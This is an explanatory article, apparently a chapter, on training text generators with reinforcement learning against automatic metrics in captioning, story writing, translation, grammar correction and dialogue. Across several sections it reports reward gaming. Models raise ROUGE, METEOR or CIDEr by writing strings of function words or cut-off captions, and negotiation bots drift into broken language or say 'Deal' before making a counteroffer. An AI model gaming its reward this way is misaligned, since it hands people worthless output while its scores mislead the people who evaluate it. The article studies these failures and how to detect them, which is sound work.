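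ROUGE-L also helps such text because it allows gaps between matching words. One of the human stories includes the sentence "The table of food was a pleasure to see!" The nonsense sentence shares "the", "was", "a" and "to" with it, in that order. With four matches between texts of seven and nine words, its F-score is $8/16=0.50$. "The food was delicious" shares three words and scores $6/13=0.46$. "I had a great time at the restaurant today" shares only one and scores 0.11. The metric compares whole stories, but the same arithmetic applies.

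Training on BLEU or CIDEr changed the scores very little. Strings of function words score poorly on both metrics, because BLEU multiplies in the precision of runs of up to four words and CIDEr gives common words little weight. But most good stories score poorly too. Wang and colleagues found that many of the stories in the test set, including coherent ones, had BLEU-3 and CIDEr scores near zero. One story matches its pictures by describing a great time at a restaurant with delicious food, but it shares almost no three-word runs with the references. When nearly every sample scores close to zero, samples barely differ from the baseline, and the model learns almost nothing from them. CIDEr training raised caption scores by more than ten points, but it hardly helped here because the human stories have so little in common.

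### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues' own solution was to replace the metric with a second neural network that learns what human stories look like. They called the method adversarial reward learning. The reward network reads one sentence at a time, picking up patterns of two, three and four words, and combines them with the features of the picture to produce a score $R$. Training alternates between the two networks. In one phase, the reward network learns to increase the gap between human and generated stories,

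$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[R]$$

In the other phase, the story generator learns by policy gradient to write stories with a higher $R$. Its objective also includes a term that favors variety, so that it does not converge on a single high-scoring story.

A fixed metric keeps rewarding a trick throughout training. But if the generator here starts writing "were to be the" in every story, the phrase becomes a sign of generated text, and the reward network learns to score it lower.

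The learned reward raised the automatic metrics only slightly, METEOR by 0.2 and CIDEr by 0.7, but the human results were much more favorable. For each of 150 albums, five judges saw a human story and a generated one and had to say which was human. They chose the generated story 38.4% of the time when the model was trained with the learned reward and 22.4% when it was trained with maximum likelihood. In a direct comparison on expressiveness, which included grammar and the absence of repetition, judges preferred the learned reward to maximum likelihood by 66.1% to 18.8% and to BLEU training by 59.1% to 26.4%.

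The model was trained against human stories, but its output exaggerated some of their imbalances. Men appeared 2.06 times as often as women in the training stories and 3.44 times as often in the generated ones. Parties, the most common event in the training stories, were even more dominant in the generated ones.

### An untrained metric as an alarm

Wang and colleagues' table suggests that tracking a metric outside the reward is an easy way to detect nonsense without reading the stories. The CIDEr score fell from 8.7 to 1.2 when the METEOR-trained model began to write nonsense, and the BLEU-4 score fell to zero when the ROUGE-trained model did.

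Rennie and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern when they trained the same captioner on each of four metrics.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

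Training on each metric produced the best score on that metric. Training on CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised the other three scores, while training on METEOR lowered them. Rennie and colleagues do not describe the METEOR-trained captions, but the drop in the other three scores would be a good reason to read some of them.

Whether a second metric reveals the problem depends on which metric is chosen. Training the story program on METEOR raised BLEU-1 from 62.3 to 68.1 and ROUGE-L from 29.7 to 30.0, so a researcher who checked only those two would have concluded that the stories had improved. BLEU-1 counts single words and, like METEOR, gives credit for well-chosen function words. The problem showed up in CIDEr and BLEU-4 because strings of function words score badly on them.

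None of the usual metrics would have helped against the cut-off captions. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, CIDEr, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores all rose during CIDEr training, while the share of captions with bad endings went from zero to nearly half. All four scores fell when the bad endings were deleted. None of these metrics measures whether a sentence is finished, so they all reward the same fragments.

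Human judges can also notice a decline that barely changes the scores. They took stories from Wang and colleagues' CIDEr-trained model for human writing 13.8% of the time, down from 22.4% before that training. The model's BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores all stayed within 0.1 of their earlier values, and CIDEr, the reward, fell by 0.6. Liu and colleagues' raters preferred the SPIDEr model even though the model trained on the four older metrics scored higher on all four.

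A falling score doesn't always mean the captions got worse. Phan and colleagues first trained their video captioner on human captions, giving more weight to those with high CIDEr scores, and then on its own samples. The second stage raised CIDEr from 49.7 to 53.6 but lowered BLEU-4 from 44.1 to 41.9, even with the end mark included. Phan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the captions may have become worse, or their longer phrases may just have differed more from the references.

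A sharp drop in a metric the model isn't being trained on is a good reason to stop training and read the output, but steady scores are weak evidence that the text is sound. Counting a known fault directly is more reliable. Guo and colleagues counted captions that end in an article or preposition, which takes only a few lines of code and no reference captions, and the count revealed a failure that had raised every score they reported.

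## Translation and grammar correction: rising scores with little visible damage

Translation systems trained on BLEU or a closely related metric raised their scores, as summarizers and captioners did on their own metrics. Human ratings of the translations held steady or improved. A program that corrects learners' English improved on both its metric and human ratings.

### Google's translator

In 2016, Google was preparing to replace its phrase-based translator, which assembled sentences from stored phrases, with a neural network. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried to refine the network by reinforcement learning. They first trained the English-to-French network on 36 million sentence pairs for about six days on 96 graphics processors, so reinforcement learning began with a strong model.

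Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they devised a sentence-level score called GLEU as the reward. It counts all n-grams of one to four words together. With $M$ matches, $N_{out}$ n-grams in the output and $N_{ref}$ in the reference,

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{M}{N_{out}},\ \frac{M}{N_{ref}}\right)$$

Unlike BLEU, Google's GLEU credits short matches even if no four-word run matches. It takes the minimum of n-gram precision and recall, so a short output is penalized for low recall and a long one for low precision, without a separate brevity penalty. This also makes it harder to raise the score by padding. Once the output is as long as the reference, extra words raise GLEU only if the share of their n-grams that match is higher than the current score, whereas under ROUGE's F-score that share only has to exceed half the current score.

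GLEU can still score ungrammatical text above fluent text, however. In the earlier horse example, each text has 26 n-grams. The fluent sentence "a rider galloped a horse by the sea" matches four of them and scores 0.15, while the broken "the man a horse the . the beach" matches nine and scores 0.35.

For each source sentence, the training program sampled 15 translations and used their average score as the baseline. Wu and colleagues kept a small likelihood term in the objective and trained until BLEU stopped improving on a development set (separate sentences for checking progress). For French, this took 400,000 steps, or about three days.

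| English into | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

The single-model scores are averages over eight models. The German models gained about 0.4 points on the development set, but the gain did not carry over to the test set.

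Part of the French gain came from fixing a fault that a better decoder could also fix. Beam search favors short translations because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole. Wu and colleagues corrected for this with a length adjustment and a penalty for leaving source words untranslated. Reward training raised the development score from 30.3 to 32.0 without these corrections and about half as much, from 31.4 to 32.2, with them. It had apparently taught the network to translate the whole sentence, a real improvement but one the corrected decoder already provided.

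The human evaluation covered 500 English sentences. Raters saw four French translations of each side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect in meaning and grammar). The eight combined models averaged 4.46 before reward training and 4.44 after. The phrase-based system averaged 3.87, and human translations 4.82.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that raters may not notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU points, or that BLEU may not match what people value. Before reward training, the neural system beat the phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. By a rough comparison, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues concluded that the results "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality" and left reward training out of their experiments on Google's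 production data. Because the rating scale included grammar, the ratings are also fair evidence against serious damage. A drop in readability like the one in the 2017 summarization experiment would have been obvious here.

### Minimum risk training

Many translation researchers used a different update rule, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) brought to neural networks in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. For each source sentence $x$, the program draws a set $S$ of candidate translations and minimizes their average loss:

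$$\tilde R(\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the loss, usually the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score against the reference $y^*$. The weights $Q$ add up to 1 within the set, so one candidate can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. Moving their weights from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the average loss from −0.50 to −0.83. The gradient contains a built-in baseline:

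$$\nabla\tilde R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\big(\Delta(y,y^*)-\tilde R\big)\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which makes the candidates' weights nearly equal. A candidate half a billion times less probable than another still gets about 90% of the other's weight. They drew up to 100 samples per sentence and added the reference to the set.

Starting from a maximum-likelihood model, the method raised BLEU by five to seven points on five Chinese-English test sets. BLEU rose from 29.88 to 31.30 for English to French and from 16.45 to 18.02 for English to German. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese gains were larger because the Chinese data had four references per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese differs more from English than French and German do.

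Two people compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the BLEU-trained model in about 54% of cases and the maximum-likelihood model in 23%, and saw no difference in the rest. In one example, the maximum-likelihood model wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant" and the BLEU-trained model wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants". The study was small, but people can notice a gain of several BLEU points much more easily than Google's gain of 0.81.

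The choice of metric mattered even in translation. Shen and colleagues also trained a model on TER, which measures how many edits would turn the output into the reference, so a lower score is better.

| Training loss | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

NIST is a metric similar to BLEU that gives more credit for rare n-grams. Training on TER improved TER by seven points but lowered NIST by more than a quarter. Similarly, the picture stories' CIDEr scores collapsed after training on METEOR. Shen and colleagues do not describe the TER-trained translations, so it is unknown whether they were ungrammatical, incomplete or merely plain.

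### A grammar corrector and the other GLEU

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to rewrite learners' English. Their reward was also called GLEU, but it is a different metric from Google's. (A 2007 measure of sentence fluency had the same name as well.) Grammar correction needs a metric of its own because most of a learner's sentence is usually right. A program that copies its input unchanged shares many n-grams with the reference and gets a high BLEU score for doing nothing. The grammar-correction GLEU therefore subtracts n-grams that the program kept from the source although the human corrector removed them. For a source $S$, an output $H$ and a reference $R$, it replaces BLEU's precision with

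$$p'_n=\frac{N(H,R)-\big[N(H,S)-N(H,S,R)\big]}{N(H)}$$

where $N$ counts the n-grams that the listed texts share. The rest of the formula is the same as BLEU's.

Suppose a learner writes "she go home" and the reference is "she goes home". Copying the learner's sentence matches two of three words, but this version of GLEU lowers the word precision from 2/3 to 1/3 because "go" appears in the source and not in the reference. The correction "she went home" also matches two words and keeps its 2/3. BLEU's word precision would be 2/3 for both. GLEU therefore directly penalizes errors left over from the source. If the program introduces a new error, the affected n-grams only fail to match, as in any overlap metric.

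*GLEU Without Tuning* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016) compared metrics with a human ranking of the systems in a 2014 grammar-correction contest. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.549 for the paper's revised version of GLEU and −0.125 for BLEU. Using BLEU as the reward here would have meant training on a metric that tended to rank the systems in the wrong order.

Sakaguchi and colleagues trained their network by maximum likelihood for 600,000 updates and then on the reward for another 600,000. The comparison network had only maximum-likelihood training, for 900,000 updates. On the test set, reward training raised GLEU from 52.75 to 53.98. Workers on Mechanical Turk also ranked the outputs of several systems for 200 test sentences, and the TrueSkill program converted their rankings into scores. The reward-trained network scored 0.111, the maximum-likelihood network −0.110,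 the uncorrected sentences −0.760 and human corrections 1.565. On both measures, reward training closed about 13% of the gap between the maximum-likelihood network and human correctors.

The published outputs still contain many errors. A learner wrote that successful people "use the people money and use there idea". The maximum-likelihood network replaced "there idea" with "it" and lost part of the meaning. The reward-trained network wrote "use the people 's money and use their idea", which corrects two errors but not the whole sentence. In another example, it left "the lots of special products" uncorrected. The gain in human evaluation is modest, and the reward-trained network had 300,000 more updates in total. Still, the result shows that training on an overlap metric can improve grammar when the metric penalizes grammatical errors.

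### Whether the reward caused the gains

Translation may have escaped damage because reward training hardly changed what the systems wrote. Choshen and colleagues argued that much of the improvement comes from making already probable words more probable, which they called the peakiness effect. The effect occurs even when the reward is uninformative. If every sample gets a reward of 1, each update makes the sampled words more probable. These updates cancel out in expectation, but the model usually samples words that are already probable. When Choshen and colleagues simulated single updates with a constant reward, the ten most probable words gained probability far more often than they lost it.

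They then tested the idea on a German-English translator. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with BLEU as the reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. During BLEU training, the average entropy of the word probabilities, which is lower when the model is more certain, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. The ranking of the words changed little. When the original model did not rank the reference word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time. After training, more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change further down.

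The constant-reward result is strong evidence that a gain of 0.4 BLEU points does not prove a model learned from BLEU. It is weaker evidence that peakiness caused the gain. If training sharpened the probabilities without changing their order, greedy decoding would produce the same text. Any gain would have to come from beam search, which compares whole sequences, or from changes in the order of tokens with similar probabilities. Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training does not maximize the expected reward. In their small counterexample, the model has one parameter, and the reward is highest when it is 0.25, but the method converges to about 0.295. This shows that the usual justification for the method is wrong, but not that the method fails in practice.

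Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the comparison in two settings. In the first, they trained a German-English model on TED talks and then applied reward training to the same talks. BLEU rose from 34.12 to at most 34.68, compared with 34.13 when the reward was constant. In the second, the original model had been trained on a different collection of texts, so it had much more to learn about the talks.

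| Training on the talks | BLEU | Change in probability of the top word | Change in probability of the reference word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | +0.52 | −0.12 |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| BLEU reward with baseline | 24.53 | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 27.08 | +0.48 | +0.13 |

The constant reward made the model more certain than any BLEU reward did, but it lowered the probability of the reference words. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that translation quality fell during this run, so the table's 20.35 is probably the model's score before any reward updates. A smaller learning rate prevented this but added only 0.09 points. Training the model on its own translations of the talks, without any reward, did not help either. Sharpening alone therefore cannot explain gains of four to seven points.

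The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choshen and colleagues used a model that had little left to gain, and in that situation an uninformative reward can produce a similar small improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found small gains in that situation, though they did not reproduce the gain from a constant reward, and they found large gains when the model was unfamiliar with the texts. With unfamiliar texts, they did find some link between gains and sharpness, as sampling at a lower temperature made the model both more certain and more accurate. Both studies measured success by BLEU and collected no human ratings. A model that gained seven BLEU points clearly learned from the metric, but neither study checked whether its sentences had become less fluent.

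Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) had found similarly small gains with stronger models in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Reward training raised English-German BLEU from 27.02 to 27.23 and Chinese-English from 24.29 to 24.72. Adding monolingual text, paired with machine translations, to the maximum-likelihood training raised the Chinese-English score to 26.13.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, did have people read translations of unfamiliar texts. They trained German-English models on medical texts and tested them on four other kinds, including film subtitles and the Koran. On these texts, the models often hallucinated, writing fluent sentences unrelated to the source. One translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". Minimum risk training on BLEU reduced the share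 of hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another, but barely changed BLEU on medical texts.

However, a translation counted as a hallucination only if it was at least partly fluent. Wang and Sennrich found that some translations stopped counting as hallucinations because they had become more accurate, and others because they had become less fluent. A Koran verse about not listening to deniers was first translated as "Do not drive or use machines", and after BLEU training as "Do not apply to dleugner", which ends in a mangled German word. They reasonably prefer the second because it attempts to translate the source. But some of the apparent improvement comes from lost fluency, and they do not report how much.

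A similar dispute has arisen over rewards for mathematical reasoning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard test, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards activate memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards make a model more certain, as Choshen and colleagues had seen in translation, but that this alone does not improve its answers.

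### Why translation held up better

The most convincing explanation is that a source sentence leaves a translator less freedom than a photograph leaves a captioner. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that human translations of the same English sentences scored 44.8 BLEU against each other in French and 34.0 in German. Human captions of the same photograph scored only 19.5, even when compared with several references. Unlike a captioner that stops at "on a", a translator can usually find the next noun in the source, so finishing the phrase scores higher than stopping.

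Grammar correction leaves a model even less freedom than translation. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measured how many edits separate two references for the same input, relative to their length, and found much smaller differences in grammar correction than in translation. Their grammar corrector gave its most probable output 40% of the total probability on average. During reward training, such a model would mostly sample sensible corrections. Across tasks, more freedom also went with more severe failures, from grammar correction at the low end to picture stories at the high end. But those experiments also differed in their metrics, networks and data, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

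A strong warm start probably helped too. Google's French model had learned from more than a hundred times as many examples as the 2017 summarizer had on CNN/Daily Mail. Wu, Tian and colleagues found that a baseline made no difference to their translators, and suspected that the models' probabilities were so concentrated that the samples were all much alike. A model like that seldom samples a broken sentence. But a strong warm start cannot be the whole explanation, because the summarizers and captioners that failed also had warm starts, and Shen and colleagues got their largest gains confirmed by human raters with much weaker translators than Google's.

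Counting longer n-grams seems to prevent incoherent strings of words better than it prevents a missing last word. In the picture stories, strings of function words scored well on ROUGE-L and METEOR but poorly on BLEU-4. CIDEr also counts runs of up to four words, but captioners trained on it still cut captions off at "with a". Google's GLEU adds all n-gram lengths together, so single-word matches still raise the score.

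Training length explains less. Google's reward stage lasted half as long as its maximum-likelihood stage, and Sakaguchi and colleagues gave both stages the same number of updates. Google also stopped training when BLEU levelled off, a rule that would not have caught a model that was raising BLEU by writing worse sentences. Still, some damage may appear only late. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a family of translation models trained mainly on learned metrics, reports that repetitive outputs in the later stages of reinforcement learning could make training collapse. The developers added a repetition penalty to the reward. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, weighted an overlap metric and a learned one equally in its final reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

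## Dialogue systems trained on hand-made rewards

There are even more ways to reply to a message than to caption a photograph. If a friend suggests seeing a film, one can agree, refuse, ask which film or propose dinner instead, and these replies may have no words in common. Overlap metrics therefore suit chatbots badly, and some researchers designed rewards that need no reference. Some of these rewards scored the replies themselves, while others scored only the outcome of the conversation, such as a good deal in a negotiation. Training on outcomes alone could ruin a program's English, even though no metric had favored bad text.

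### Overlap metrics on conversations

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) gives an example in which one person asks what to do tonight and another suggests a movie. In the reference reply, the first person turns the movie down and wants to do something active. The reply "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is just as natural, but it shares no words with the reference and gets a BLEU score of zero.

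They then measured how well the metrics agree with people. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how reasonable replies were in context, on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies were to 20 casual Twitter conversations and 20 technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. For each conversation, the volunteers saw five replies: one chosen at random, two that programs had retrieved from a database, one that a neural network had generated, and one that a person had written. The table shows the rank correlations between the metrics and the human ratings.

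| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The word-vector metric compares numerical representations of word meaning, so it can credit synonyms, but it did no better than BLEU. With only 100 replies per collection, correlations below about 0.2 can't be distinguished from zero, so no metric had a demonstrable relationship with the ratings on Ubuntu. Four-word matches contributed little even to the BLEU-4 result on Twitter. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above a billionth, and the rest differed only through a smoothing constant that lets shorter matches count slightly. A chatbot would have little to learn from a reward this close to zero for almost every sample, as happened when the picture-story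 program was trained on BLEU.

The survey does not show whether the metrics would detect broken text. Liu, Lowe and colleagues did not ask about fluency, because people had written four of the five replies to each message.

### Three rewards for a better conversation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wanted to make chatbots less dull rather than more fluent. Chatbots trained by maximum likelihood on film subtitles answered many questions with "I don't know", and when two of them talked to each other, they soon got stuck, for example repeating "See you later" back and forth. Li and colleagues designed three rewards for a reply $a$.

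The first reward, for ease of answering, uses a list $S$ of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". A fixed maximum-likelihood chatbot estimates how probable each dull response $s$, of $N_s$ words, would be as an answer to $a$:

$$r_1=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid a)$$

The less likely $a$ is to draw a dull answer, the higher the reward.

The second reward, for new information, compares the chatbot's reply with its own previous turn. The encoder turns each of them into a vector, $h_{i+1}$ and $h_i$, and the reward is higher when the vectors point in different directions:

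$$r_2=-\log\cos(h_i,h_{i+1})$$

Neither formula requires a grammatical reply. Li and colleagues added the third reward, for semantic coherence, partly to keep ungrammatical replies from scoring well. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the last two turns of the conversation, it is

$$r_3=\frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a\mid q_i,p_i)+\frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{back}(q_i\mid a)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the reply's words according to the fixed chatbot. That chatbot learned from human dialogue, so it gives broken sentences a low probability. The second term comes from a chatbot trained in reverse, which estimates how probable the previous turn is given the reply. It favors replies that fit the conversation over ones like "I don't know", which could follow almost anything.

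The total reward is $0.25r_1+0.25r_2+0.5r_3$. Suppose the fixed chatbot gives the words of a fluent reply an average probability of 0.2 and those of a broken one 0.01. The broken reply then loses $0.5\times(\log 0.2-\log 0.01)=1.5$ points. To regain those points through $r_1$ alone, it would have to make each word of the dull answers about 400 times less probable. These probabilities are invented, but the weights show that this reward did protect grammar.

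Li and colleagues started with a maximum-likelihood model and first rewarded it for replies with high mutual information, a score built from the same two probabilities as $r_3$. Then they had two copies of the model exchange messages for up to five turns and trained on the full reward. Crowd workers compared the resulting model with the mutual-information model.

| Question | New model better | Older model better | Tie |
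|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The new model's single replies were about as good as the older model's, which suggests that the rewards did no obvious damage to the language, although nobody rated grammar separately. Its large gain was in whole conversations. The new model scored 1.28 on BLEU and the older one 1.44, so a researcher relying on BLEU would have chosen the older model, even though people preferred the new model's conversations.

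The reward still had gaps. Because $r_2$ compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, a conversation could fall into a longer loop, with the two copies of the model repeatedly asking each other's name and age. The model also tended to end its replies with a question, and sometimes changed the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-made reward cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good, and say that rewards from people would be better.

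### The negotiation game

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's AI laboratory, used a reward that ignores the wording. Two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the objects, which add up to 10 points, and the values are set so that the players cannot both get all 10. They exchange messages in English, and then each separately records the division they agreed on. If the records conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, they may also give up and take zero.

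In one game, the program and a person divided a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the program, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The person valued the book at 3 points, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The program held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, while the person took the balls and scored 6.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 games between people and trained a network by maximum likelihood to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practice against another copy of itself, a method called self-play. After each game, the training program gave every word $x_t$ that the learning agent had written the credit

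$$R(x_t)=\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's points, $\mu$ is the average from earlier games, $T$ is the length of the dialogue, and $\gamma=0.95$ gives later words slightly more credit. An agent that got 10 points with gibberish would receive exactly the same credit as one that got them with good English.

When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the dialogues diverged from human language. The paper mentions this in one sentence without examples, but a transcript soon appeared in the press. In the version in Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), one agent, Alice, repeats variations of "balls have zero to me to me to me". The other, Bob, answers with lines such as "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. A Facebook spokesperson said conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

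It is unclear whether the repetitions meant anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview that repeating a word five times could mean wanting five of an item. The linguist Mark Liberman noted in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* that the lines strongly resemble what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense. Repetition is a common fault of such networks, and Lewis and colleagues published no test of whether changing the number of repetitions changed the deal.

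They used two fixes. First, they updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the original model that imitated human players, because a private code is useless with a partner that cannot learn it. Second, after every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one maximum-likelihood update on the human games.

The agent's language then stayed close to English. Its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues note that part of this rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language. Facebook reported in its announcement of the research that most people who played against the bots did not realize they were talking to a program.

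Training against the fixed imitation model taught the agent tactics that worked less well on people. It averaged 7.1 points to the imitation model's 4.2, but only 4.3 against people, where the model without reinforcement learning averaged 4.7. The agent scored lower than that model because more of its games ended without a deal. Repeating the same demand worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

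Another version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation would continue after each possible message. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the human games that such words usually come just before the end. The sentences were good English, but "deal" no longer meant that the program accepted the offer.

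### The story that Facebook shut the bots down

At the end of July 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its chatbots after they invented their own language. According to a timeline by the fact-checking site BOOM, the Independent ran a headline saying this, and the International Business Times asked whether humans had "just create[d] Frankenstein". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) recounts that Britain's Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

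Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the drift in the bots' language was neither important nor particularly surprising. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, he said, so when the language drifted, they stopped those experiments and changed the training. A company spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying the researchers had not set out to study an invented language. Batra wrote on Facebook that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible" and that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI.

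The story of an emergency shutdown also doesn't fit the dates. Facebook described both the drift and the training that prevented it in its announcement of 14 June, more than six weeks before the headlines about a shutdown.

Some corrections introduced a smaller mistake. The Register wrote that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug. According to Lewis, the agents did what they were programmed to do. In the early experiments, the researchers had rewarded them only for achieving their goal, not for using good English.

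### A controlled test of language drift

The negotiation game is a poor setting for measuring drift because it has no correct English message to compare with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game that does have one. The first network translates a French caption into English, and the second translates that English into German. The first network's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption, so it does not score the English itself.

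Lee and colleagues first trained both networks by maximum likelihood on TED talks, then trained them together on captions of about 30,000 pictures. The second network kept learning by maximum likelihood, so it could adapt to whatever the first one wrote. Each caption also had a human English version, which they used only for testing. A fall in the BLEU score of the English messages indicates drift, while the BLEU score of the German measures how well the two networks performed their task.

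They tested two additions to the reward. One was the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. The other, visual grounding, measured how well the message identified the right photograph, as scored by a network that matches captions with pictures.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
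| Both, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, Wikipedia language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, Wikipedia language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, caption language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, caption language model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. For a French caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the", then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. The second network still produced a correct German sentence about an old man, although the message did not contain the word "man". Lee and colleagues had imposed the limit because messages otherwise became extremely long. Like the captioner trained on SPICE, the first network had no incentive to stop.

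Words also changed meaning. In one run, the first network wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although no training text connected the two. The second network had learned to translate "punk" as "Kind", the German for child, so the substitution did not lower the reward.

The two constraints helped with different kinds of words. Lee and colleagues compared the networks' output with human references for TED talks, by kind of word. Without a constraint, the first network produced only 57% of the references' determiners (words like "the" and "a") and 38% of their nouns. The language model raised determiners to 72% but nouns only to 39%. Adding grounding raised nouns to 43% and verbs from 18% to 26%. A language model scores how much a message resembles English, regardless of whether it is about the right picture. Training with the language model alone produced messages that had drifted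 further from the human captions than those from training with both constraints, yet a language model rated them slightly more probable.

The benefit of grounding is less certain than that of the language model. Grounding raised the English score by only one to two points, and repeated runs of the same setup often differed by as much. Lee and colleagues report a significance test, but it compares sentences from one run of each method and so ignores this variation. Still, grounding helped in all five comparisons. The choice of language model mattered at least as much, since a model trained on captions did better without grounding than the Wikipedia model did with it.

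The constraints also improved the German, so drift was not necessary for success here, even though it accompanied a higher reward. The networks could communicate better in something close to English than in the code they developed without the constraints.

### How drift differs from metric gaming

The negotiation reward correctly scored the deals Alice and Bob reached, but it didn't depend on whether their messages were English. This differs from metric gaming, where the reward is an inaccurate measure of the text's quality, as when CIDEr gave higher scores to captions cut off after "with a".

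If a good message and a broken one lead to the same deal, training on the outcome favors neither. Random differences between samples can then move the model away from ordinary language, and nothing moves it back. Once the partner has adapted to an odd expression, that expression becomes the one that works. A better measure of the deal would not help, so the designers have to add some pressure toward ordinary language, such as human examples, a language model, or a partner that understands only English.

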